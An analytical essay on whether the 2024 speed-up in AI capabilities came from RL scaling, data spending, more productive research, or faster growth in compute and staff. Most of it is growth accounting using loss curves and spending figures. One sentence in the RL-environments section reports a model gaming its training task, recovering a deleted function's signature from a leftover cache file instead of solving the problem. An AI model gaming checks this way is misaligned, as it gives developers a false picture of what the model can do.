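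In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. Companies were already working to raise their RL spending to hundreds of millions and then billions. This spending could grow that quickly only because it began as a small part of the budget.

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on RL. Multiplying RL compute by 100 roughly doubles the total, from 101 to 200. Multiplying RL compute by 100 again raises the total about fiftyfold, to 10,100. If capability rises with the logarithm of RL compute, both increases add the same amount of capability.

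Growth in pretraining delays this problem without removing it. Suppose RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows 100-fold a year, while pretraining grows fourfold. RL gains on pretraining by a factor of 25 each year and has a factor of 100 to make up, so it catches up after

log 100 / log 25 = 1.43 years

or about 17 months. By then RL compute has grown more than 700-fold, but total training compute has grown only about 6.4-fold a year. Another year at the same rates would multiply the total by 52. A company that can afford only fourfold growth has to slow RL to about the same pace.

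The assumed rate is realistic for OpenAI's early reasoning models. RL compute grew tenfold from o1 to o3, and Ord infers a similar increase from o3 to GPT-5, which would be a total increase of about 100-fold in less than a year.

Adding RL to total compute is not enough to explain the faster gains. In the earlier example, matching the speed-up on Epoch AI's index required effective compute to grow about 99-fold a year. If total training compute grew 6.4-fold a year instead of fourfold, efficiency would still have to grow about 15-fold a year, compared with threefold before the break.

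RL explains more of the speed-up when it is counted as a separate input, because the first FLOP spent on it added much more capability than the same number spent on pretraining. By Ord's conversion, a 100-fold increase in RL compute is equivalent to a 4.6-fold increase in pretraining compute. That would raise growth in effective compute from 12-fold to about 56-fold a year and make the index rise 1.6 times as fast. The measured speed-up was 1.85 times, so RL alone could account for most of it. Once RL compute grows only fourfold a year, the speed-up shrinks to about 1.2 times.

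RL can explain less of the acceleration if Ord's pessimism about it is justified. If newer methods are more efficient, RL explains more of the past gains and will also add more after its growth slows.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it would grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. In October 2025 Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 before cheap RL scaling ended. Early in 2026 another forecast applied this reasoning to METR's time horizons, which were then doubling about every 3.5 months. In that forecast, growth would slow during 2026 and return to the old seven-month doubling in 2027, though progress might speed up instead.

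No clear slowdown had appeared by December 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and the fast trend continued on METR's longer tasks.

This is weaker evidence against the forecast than it may seem. If the best models' horizon had doubled every 3.5 months from GPT-5's level in August 2025, it would have reached about 54 hours by December 2026. If growth had slowed steadily through 2026 to a doubling every seven months by the end of the year, it would have reached about 32 hours. Both figures are close to the recent models' horizon of about a working week, and METR's uncertainty about a single model can be larger than the gap between them. Data from 2027 should make the two paths much easier to tell apart.

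Growth in pretraining could also have hidden a slowdown in RL. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos costs about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it is about five times as large. Anthropic may have made an unusually big increase in training compute that it cannot keep repeating. SemiAnalysis also reports that OpenAI has fixed earlier problems with pretraining and can scale it again.

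Companies also began scaling RL at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that Anthropic's faster progress since late 2025 was the same boost arriving later. A series of one-time boosts at different companies could keep the overall record rising quickly for longer than any single boost lasted.

### Data, expert labour and RL environments

RL also requires problems for models to practise on, so developers build or buy environments in which a model can act and receive a score. A programming environment, for example, might contain code and a set of tests. Anthropic has thousands of these environments, according to 凤凰网.

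Models need more tasks as they improve, because they no longer learn anything from problems they always solve. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor and created harder ones during the run. In one kind of task, an AI agent removes a feature from working software, and the model has to rebuild it so that the software passes the original tests. Tasks are easy to produce this way, but checking them takes work. In one case, Composer 2.5 recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file instead of working it out.

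Companies also pay experts to write problems, solutions and scoring rules. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had more than $1 billion in revenue as of August 2025, and Epoch AI thinks Surge's competitor Scale AI was probably in a similar position. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including RL environments. Training compute doesn't include any of this spending, so its effects are also part of the residual.

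The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. As Epoch AI summarises his case, developers have spent enormous effort and money moving from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to perform. Microsoft's Phi models illustrate how much well-chosen synthetic data can achieve.

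Distillation shows that gains of this kind can be large. DistilBERT, distilled from an early language model called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. In Patel and Han's experiments, newer data saved more compute than newer model recipes did, which also supports Millidge's argument.

The main objection is that some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast efficiency growth. Epoch AI concludes that better data is important but may not explain the whole residual. Most of Millidge's evidence also concerns the quality of the data, which does not settle how much of the improvement companies bought. Data can improve through a larger input, such as hiring ten times as many experts, or through research, such as a better filter for existing text. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly counts higher spending on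 data separately from algorithmic progress, which it credits with perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress.

Spending on data can explain the acceleration only if it also grew faster than before or started to produce more per dollar. The public figures give its size at about one date, not its yearly growth. They show that a large input is missing from the accounts, but not how much of the speed-up it caused.

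### Whether RL was an input or a discovery

Calling RL an uncounted input can give too little credit to research. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* argues that o1 improved on GPT-4o through a major algorithmic innovation, not through much more training compute. Companies had plenty of compute before o1, but they could not use it for reasoning training until someone found a way to make that training work. Compute efficiency is meant to measure discoveries that give a much better model for a few percent more compute.

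The results of RL also depend on the training recipe. In Khatri's experiments, some recipes stopped improving at a lower pass rate than others, however much compute they received. When a developer increases RL compute tenfold and changes its recipe at the same time, the result is due partly to spending and partly to research.

Finding a way to train reasoning can explain a sudden jump in capability, and multiplying RL compute afterwards can explain a period of faster gains. Neither keeps progress fast once RL is a large part of the budget. For progress to stay fast, researchers would have to keep finding improvements of similar value more often than they did before 2024.

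## The case that research became more productive

Kaplan argued in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has produced most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. People who favour the productivity explanation add that methods now improve faster than they used to, so AI companies get more capability from each FLOP. Kaplan's article offers as evidence figures for training compute and a curve of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before RL begins.

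### How little compute recent Claude models used

Some 2026 Claude models set new capability records after being trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is only five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. If the largest training runs had grown fourfold a year since GPT-4, a run in March 2026 would have used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than ten times as much as these Claude models.

Kaplan adds that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. Vladimir Nesov, a forum user who replied to backslashN, gives an example from his own work. He had guessed the size of the Claude Opus 4 models partly from what Anthropic charges for them. His guess was 650 billion active parameters (the ones that process each token) and 120 training tokens per active parameter. The usual formula then gives

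6 × (650 × 10⁹) × (120 × 650 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

After Anthropic's statement he lowered the guess to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, which gives

6 × (450 × 10⁹) × (60 × 450 × 10⁹) ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The estimate changed by a factor of four between versions, though both can fit Anthropic's prices because outsiders do not know how fully the company uses its chips when it serves a model.

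Such errors matter for growth accounting only if they change over time. If outsiders had overestimated the compute used for every Claude model fourfold, correcting the error would change neither the growth rate of compute nor the residual. If they overestimated recent models by more than older ones, compute grew more slowly than they thought and efficiency grew faster. Kaplan's limit covers only one year's models, so it can't be used to tell which of these happened.

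Anson Ho of Epoch AI observed that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which fits Kaplan's figures. The accounting rule counts all such gains as efficiency, though some may have come from companies spending more on data.

### Compute multipliers

Dario Amodei calls an improvement in compute efficiency a compute multiplier. In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, he explained that a multiplier of 2 lets a company reach the same score on a coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million. By his account, leading companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes find one of about 2, and very occasionally find one of about 10. Multipliers compound, so four of 1.2 are together worth slightly more than one of 2.

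Amodei also thought that the pace had risen. In 2020 his team estimated algorithmic progress at a factor of 1.68 a year, and in 2025 he guessed that the figure was about 4. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 2025 guess includes gains from cheaper hardware and more efficient use of it, which the 2020 estimate left out. If they were comparable, they would imply growth 2.7 times as fast, enough to support the productivity explanation.

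Amodei wrote that companies usually put the whole gain from a multiplier into training a smarter model rather than saving money, and often raise the budget as well, because a more intelligent model is worth so much to them. A company that finds a multiplier of 2 keeps its compute the same or increases it, and trains a model that would once have needed at least twice as much. Spending and efficiency then rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate in data from released models.

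### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss offers a way to look at one stage of training separately. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Researchers give the model text that it did not see in training and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, and so on for all N tokens. A model that was certain of every token would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

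In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that loss should be a standard measure of progress. His article appeared twelve days before Kaplan's. A good predictor of text is also a good compressor of it, because expected tokens take less space to store. In his view, most other techniques in AI only make use of the intelligence that comes from training such a compressor. Loss also has practical advantages over benchmarks, since it takes longer to level off and developers can measure it before RL starts.

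If training methods stay the same, loss falls predictably as compute rises, so a lower loss from the same compute is direct evidence of better pretraining methods or data. But both companies plotted loss against time, and neither published the compute behind each point, so a drop in loss could come either from better methods or data, or from larger training runs. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would separate the two explanations.

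### OpenAI's curve

Pachocki published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732. These losses mean that GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 47%.

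Most of that fall happened in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the released models' loss. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

A sevenfold change is too large to take as a change in the speed of research, so the earlier pace must have been unusually slow. Over a short range, loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. If effective compute for pretraining had grown 12-fold a year before the break, it would have had to grow 12⁷-fold, or about 36 million-fold, a year afterwards.

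gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a reason. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After fixing its problems, OpenAI could apply all of that research together and also use compute that it had not been able to put into pretraining before. On this account researchers worked at an ordinary pace throughout, and only the use of their results came late.

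Loss fell by about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, a more plausible rate because it averages over the delay and the catch-up. The next models should help show which of the two accounts is right. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once loss is between 0.68 and 0.70. Starting from 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about ten weeks at the 2026 pace, but in about nine months at the average pace.

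The measurements have problems too. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a worry that OpenAI did not correct for GPT-4o's new way of dividing text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could hide some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Toby Ord suspects the shape of the whole curve is an artefact. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. The test set also consists of code, so training on more code could lower the loss without a comparable improvement elsewhere.

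### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan responded with the losses of Anthropic's models since the first Claude. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because Anthropic uses its own data and units. The Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) lists many of the loss values alongside scores on Anthropic's capability index, the AECI.

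| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
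| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

机器之心 describes the curve as much steeper in 2026. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year between the first Claude (0.313, March 2023) and Mythos Preview (0.250, April 2026). It then fell by about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast, between Mythos Preview and the unreleased November model. This comparison exaggerates the change because it starts from a released model and ends with an unreleased one.

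Some of the earlier fall probably came from compute. The three Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025 all had a loss of 0.279, and the next value 机器之心 gives is for Mythos Preview. Judging by its price, that model appears to have been several times larger than earlier ones.

Opus 5.5 is better evidence for improved methods. It belongs to a smaller class of model than Fable, yet it has a lower loss than Fable 5, which was released three months earlier. Nesov infers that Anthropic had found new multipliers that raised effective compute about threefold. But a smaller model doesn't always take less compute to train, since a developer can train it on more text. It can also learn from a larger model's outputs, as Nesov suspects some earlier Opus models did.

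### Capability gains that loss does not register

Pretraining loss leaves out everything that RL adds, as Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o1 showed. Among Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although their losses were the same. Fable 5.2 (loss 0.237) scored 179.4, 3.6 points higher than the unreleased August model (loss 0.238).

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress loss fails to capture in models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same loss, scores on the ECI rose 52% as fast as the record for all such models (95% interval 35% to 75%). About half of the progress would therefore have continued with no improvement in loss. The result held for code, web pages and other text, but Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading companies' models.

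The record ECI score began to rise faster in 2024, but the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Lower pretraining loss therefore cannot explain OpenAI's part in the speed-up. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. If more productive research caused OpenAI's part in the speed-up, the important discoveries were in post-training.

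In 2026 the mismatch reversed. 机器之心 reports METR's finding that the ECI did not speed up nearly as much as OpenAI's loss fell. One possible reason is that gains from RL were slowing just as pretraining improved, which would fit the forecasts of a one-time RL boost. Another is that a given fall in loss does not always produce the same gain in capability.

Methods can also improve without lowering loss, and a chart of loss over time would not show that progress. GPT-4o had nearly the same loss as GPT-4 and was much cheaper to use. If OpenAI also trained it with less compute, its researchers had found compute multipliers and used them to make a cheaper model, contrary to the pattern Amodei describes.

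### Efficient training runs and productive research

Kaplan's claim that algorithmic progress has dominated is about its share of the gains, which can rise even if the pace of algorithmic progress stays the same. If training compute stops growing, all further progress counts as efficiency gains under the accounting rule, even if researchers find improvements no faster than before.

Efficiency would have to improve far faster to explain the acceleration without more training compute. In the earlier worked example, effective compute grew 12-fold a year before the 2024 break and about 99-fold a year afterwards. If training compute were fixed, efficiency would have to grow about 99-fold a year, compared with threefold before the break. That is well above Amodei's guess of 4 and Ho's of 10. RL could close part of the gap if each FLOP spent on it adds more capability than a FLOP of pretraining,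 but then the one-time boost again becomes a possible explanation.

Faster growth in efficiency would still not prove that research became more productive. Returns to research, r, compare efficiency growth with the growth of research inputs. Suppose efficiency triples each year while staff and experiments together double:

r = log 3 / log 2 ≈ 1.58

Suppose that efficiency later grows ninefold a year, while those inputs grow fourfold:

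r = log 9 / log 4 ≈ 1.58

Efficiency now grows twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, but entirely because the company does more research. Kaplan acknowledges the importance of compute, which he calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

The limit of 10²⁶ FLOP applies to single training runs and leaves out failed runs, small experiments and the salaries of the people who design them. A company could spend ten times as much on experiments, find a recipe that halves the compute needed for its final run, and report less training compute than before. The figures therefore support the claim that Anthropic trains models very efficiently, but they don't measure how much research that efficiency took.

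Both companies also chose what to publish while a policy debate was under way. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits based partly on loss, while Kaplan argues that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it does not account for RL. Anthropic has also campaigned since June 2026 to lower the legal threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and its disclosure about Claude supports that campaign. The numbers may still be right, but outsiders cannot repeat the measurements or see what the companies left out.

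METR has seen more of Anthropic's internal evidence than most outsiders. Its staff explain in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that, to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about it.

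## Whether compute, spending and researcher numbers grew faster after 2022

Steady growth in inputs produces only steady capability gains, so inputs can explain the 2024 acceleration only if they began growing faster shortly before it. The increase in their growth rate would also have to be large. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, growth in OpenAI's research compute would have had to rise from 3.3-fold a year to between 5.3-fold and 9-fold a year.

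Public figures for the leading laboratories show no change that large before the break. The one clear surge was in industry-wide purchases of AI chips in 2023.

### Training runs

The compute used in the largest training runs has long grown at a fast and fairly constant rate. An older series in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* shows the training compute of notable models growing 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports fivefold growth a year since 2020 for the largest language models. Its 90% interval is four- to sixfold, which includes the older figure.

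xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 later that year, used about 5 × 10²⁶. That is 25 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 after 28 months, or fourfold growth a year, so even the biggest spender only kept to the trend.

The largest runs also did not usually produce the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. That is growth of at most about 1.6-fold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat the best models from other companies.

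OpenAI had raised training compute about 100-fold with each numbered GPT generation, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to new reasoning methods, which made post-training a better use of money than pretraining. It roughly estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. Applying them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and training data than OpenAI had time for, given the competitive pressure to release a model. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

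Larger models did arrive in late 2025. According to a forum post, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were probably the first models to be notably larger than GPT-4 while making full use of newer techniques. The post suggests that their size suits a training run of 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute, or 2 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 stayed below 10²⁶. Either way, the larger models came more than a year after the break, and training compute for the best models was growing unusually slowly when capability sped up.

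### Chips and capital spending

Training runs use only part of the available hardware, so growth in the chip supply might have sped up even though growth in training compute did not. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months.

New purchases have grown much less steadily than that. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in a year. The computing power of newly sold chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI did not find the slowdown statistically significant, and it may only reflect buyers waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

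*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that over the past decade, investment in computing hardware grew about 2.5-fold a year and compute per dollar about 1.5-fold. Together, these rates imply that purchased compute grew about 3.8-fold a year. Growth in purchased compute was well above that rate in 2023 and has been below it since.

If additions to the stock of chips grow only 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth must slow from 3.3-fold a year towards 2.5-fold. It slowed a little in 2025, when the stock roughly tripled.

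The 2023 surge in chip purchases is the most promising explanation for the break among these inputs, because some of the new chips could have been running experiments by early 2024. But a surge followed by slower growth should have sped up capability gains only temporarily. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score instead kept rising by about 14 points a year up to November 2026, long after growth in chip purchases had slowed.

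The largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, provide most of the money for chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their expected capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion for 2026. Their spending sped up in the investment boom after ChatGPT, and by 2026 it was growing at a fairly steady 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that rate, they would have spent about $410 billion in 2025 and $240 billion in 2024. Some of the money pays for power contracts and leases on data centres that will open later, so it does not give researchers more compute straight away.

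Spending also grows at a different rate from compute, because chips get cheaper for the work they do. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. If spending rises 70% a year, the compute it buys grows by a factor of

1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5

which matches the measured growth in new chip capacity. Training runs have a similar gap: their cost rises 3.5-fold a year and their compute fivefold. Nor is the improvement in chips smooth. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then about doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Cheaper compute therefore arrived just too late to have caused the break, though it may have helped to sustain the faster pace.

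OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so how much compute they get depends on rental prices as well as spending. Todd notes that the price of compute used to fall about 30% a year but rose 30% in four months of early 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Triple the money would buy 4.3 times as much compute if prices fell by 30%, but only 2.3 times as much if they rose by 30%. Long contracts signed at older prices would reduce the effect of a price rise.

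Salaries make it even harder to convert research budgets into research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in research effort by subtracting the growth of input prices from the growth of spending. They point out that no existing price index fits AI research, since compute usually gets cheaper and wages do not.

Even a correct count of operations can understate the growth. In the year to November 2026, the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold while their computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Newer chips are especially good at generating text, which also takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning. This could matter for progress in 2026, but it provides little evidence about 2024.

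### What a single laboratory can use

The companies that set capability records use less than half of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same amount. At the end of 2025, its central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI (now SpaceXAI) added up to about 6.1 million, out of roughly 16 million in operation worldwide. The rest were used to recommend posts and advertisements, serve cloud customers, or run models from smaller developers and in other fields, such as biology.

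The world total is therefore a poor measure of the computing power available to one laboratory's researchers. OpenAI provides the best alternative because it has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which means OpenAI's computing power grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025.

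The 2025 estimate has a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.2 million, which allows for growth of 3.2-fold to 5.7-fold, so the apparent modest acceleration is uncertain. Power capacity grew about threefold in both years.

An AI laboratory's compute can grow faster than the world total only while its share of that total can still rise. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, the laboratories could keep quadrupling their compute only if the industry more than doubled its capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion.

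A laboratory also needs compute to serve its customers. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on running models for users, according to Epoch AI, so research took about 74% of the total. In 2025, the two uses took roughly equal amounts. If OpenAI's computing power grew 4.5-fold while the research share fell to 50%, research compute grew only about threefold.

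OpenAI's budget leads to a similar estimate. Epoch AI puts the company's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, or 1.8 times as much. If compute became 30% cheaper, the 2025 budget would buy about 2.6 times as much compute as the 2024 budget. Both estimates are slightly below OpenAI's long-run rate of 3.3-fold, so neither indicates acceleration.

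Data are missing for 2023, the most important year for the break. OpenAI has not disclosed its power capacity for the end of 2022, so a brief jump in its research compute could have gone unnoticed. A large jump is less likely because much of the new hardware must have been used to meet demand for ChatGPT.

Anthropic's spending did accelerate, but later. Its compute bill has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. It spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI cites reports of about $3 billion for the first quarter of 2026, so the quarterly bill more than tripled in half a year.

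How much of this went to research is unknown. In 2025, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers, according to Epoch AI's somewhat speculative breakdown of press reports. Its annualised revenue then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and serving the new customers required compute. Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for chips in xAI's data centres, which may be well above the usual price.

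### Experiments and final training runs

To find out how OpenAI divided its research compute in 2024, Epoch AI began with financial documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed it was spread over two years, so OpenAI would actually have spent $2 billion on research compute, for a total of $5 billion.

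It then estimated the cost of the final run for each model that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. GPT-4.5 was probably the most expensive. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With 60,000 chips, 120 days and $2 an hour, for example, the cost is

60,000 × 120 × 24 × $2 ≈ $350 million

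For most other models, Epoch AI estimated the FLOP and converted them to dollars. The final runs together cost about $500 million, or 10% of spending on research compute. The other 90% paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

The accounting assumption affects this share only slightly. If OpenAI spread research costs over four years instead of two, the total would be $7 billion and the final runs would make up about 7% of it. The documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter are projections.

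Two Chinese companies that went public in January 2026 had similar ratios. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Both companies are far smaller than OpenAI, with research compute budgets of $141 million and $216 million. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train.

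These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed, because developers try to keep every chip busy during a final run. Chips sit idle more often during research, while engineers debug code or wait between experiments.

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its models in full, directly measured the chip time it used to build its Olmo 3 models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports a total of 8.34 million chip-hours, with 82.2% used for development and 17.8% for final runs. The total excludes 4.9 million hours on a different kind of chip, which the team used to generate training data. Development took 68.5% of the compute for pretraining but more than 90% for every stage of post-training, where final runs are small and researchers try many variants.

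The share used for final training varies widely between open projects. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) gives less than 4% for Moshi, a speech model, and 31% for the language model BLOOM, though the BLOOM figure counts only part of its development. About 10% of Moshi's compute went to failed experiments.

Using a larger share of compute for experiments could speed up research even if total compute stayed the same. Olmo's developers had put development at about half of total compute for earlier models, and Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to 82% to added training stages, each of which needs its own tests. That increase raises experimental compute by a factor of 1.6, on top of any growth in the total. If the leading companies made the same shift around 2023, their research would have received a boost that isn't included in figures for released models.

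There is no breakdown for OpenAI from before 2024 to confirm this. But the boost could not have lasted long, because a company that already uses 90% of its research compute for experiments can increase its experiment compute by at most another 11%, even if it gives up all final runs.

### Staff

Hiring may have sped up more than research compute did. Whitfill and colleagues used a growth rate of about 1.6-fold a year for OpenAI's staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite two more recent estimates of two- to threefold growth, one for leading laboratories from 2023 to 2025 and the other for OpenAI and Anthropic from 2022 to 2024. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* gives annual staff growth of 2-fold for OpenAI and 2.4-fold for Anthropic, but only 1.4-fold for Google DeepMind.

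Differences between these sources could account for part of the apparent rise. The figures also include all employees, not just researchers. Epoch AI warns that its staff counts are not fully comparable, because OpenAI's include support staff whose equivalents at Google may work outside the AI division, and because companies outsource different tasks. Sales and customer support have also expanded. Epoch AI's study of job advertisements found growth in technical roles that help clients use AI, which increase headcount but add little to research.

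AI systems now provide some research labour too. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. This growth is too recent to explain a change in 2024.

### The inputs together

Cunningham and colleagues combine research inputs by weighting the growth rate of each by its share of spending. Leaving aside the compute that runs AI agents, for which they found no data, this gives

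growth of research effort = (labour share × growth of staff) + (compute share × growth of research compute)

where growth rates are again logarithms of yearly multiples. One estimate they cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model.

Suppose, generously, that staff growth rose from 1.6-fold to 2.5-fold a year and growth in research compute rose from 3.3-fold to fourfold. With a third of the weight on labour, growth in research effort rises from 2.6-fold to 3.4-fold a year, which is 29% faster on a logarithmic scale. With two-thirds on labour, the weight Whitfill and colleagues used in their appendix, growth is 51% faster. If research compute grew only threefold instead of fourfold, as OpenAI's seems to have done in 2025, the increases are 9% and 37%.

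These estimates range from 9% to 51%, which includes the 40% speed-up in METR's time horizons but not the 85% speed-up in the ECI. Faster hiring and somewhat faster growth in compute could therefore explain a small acceleration, but probably not one as large as the ECI's central estimate. The shortfall is larger than the gap between these percentages, because training compute for the best models was growing more slowly at the same time and efficiency gains had to make up for that too.

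| Input | Earlier growth | Recent growth | Faster in time for the 2024 break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, largest runs | 4.4-fold a year since 2010, all notable models | 5-fold a year since 2020, language models | No, roughly constant |
| Training compute, most of the best models | About 100-fold per GPT generation | At most 1.6-fold a year, 2023 to 2025 | No, it slowed |
| Computing power of newly bought chips | About 3.8-fold a year over the past decade; 6-fold in 2023 | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | Yes, but only briefly |
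| World stock of AI chips | No comparable figure | 3.3-fold a year; about 3-fold in 2025 | Probably, after the 2023 surge |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | Slower before ChatGPT | 1.7-fold a year | Partly, but some of it paid for later capacity |
| OpenAI's research compute | 3.3-fold a year | About 2.6- to 3-fold in 2025 | No sign of it, but 2023 is unknown |
| Anthropic's compute spending, including serving customers | About 4-fold a year since 2023 | More than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026 | No, too late |
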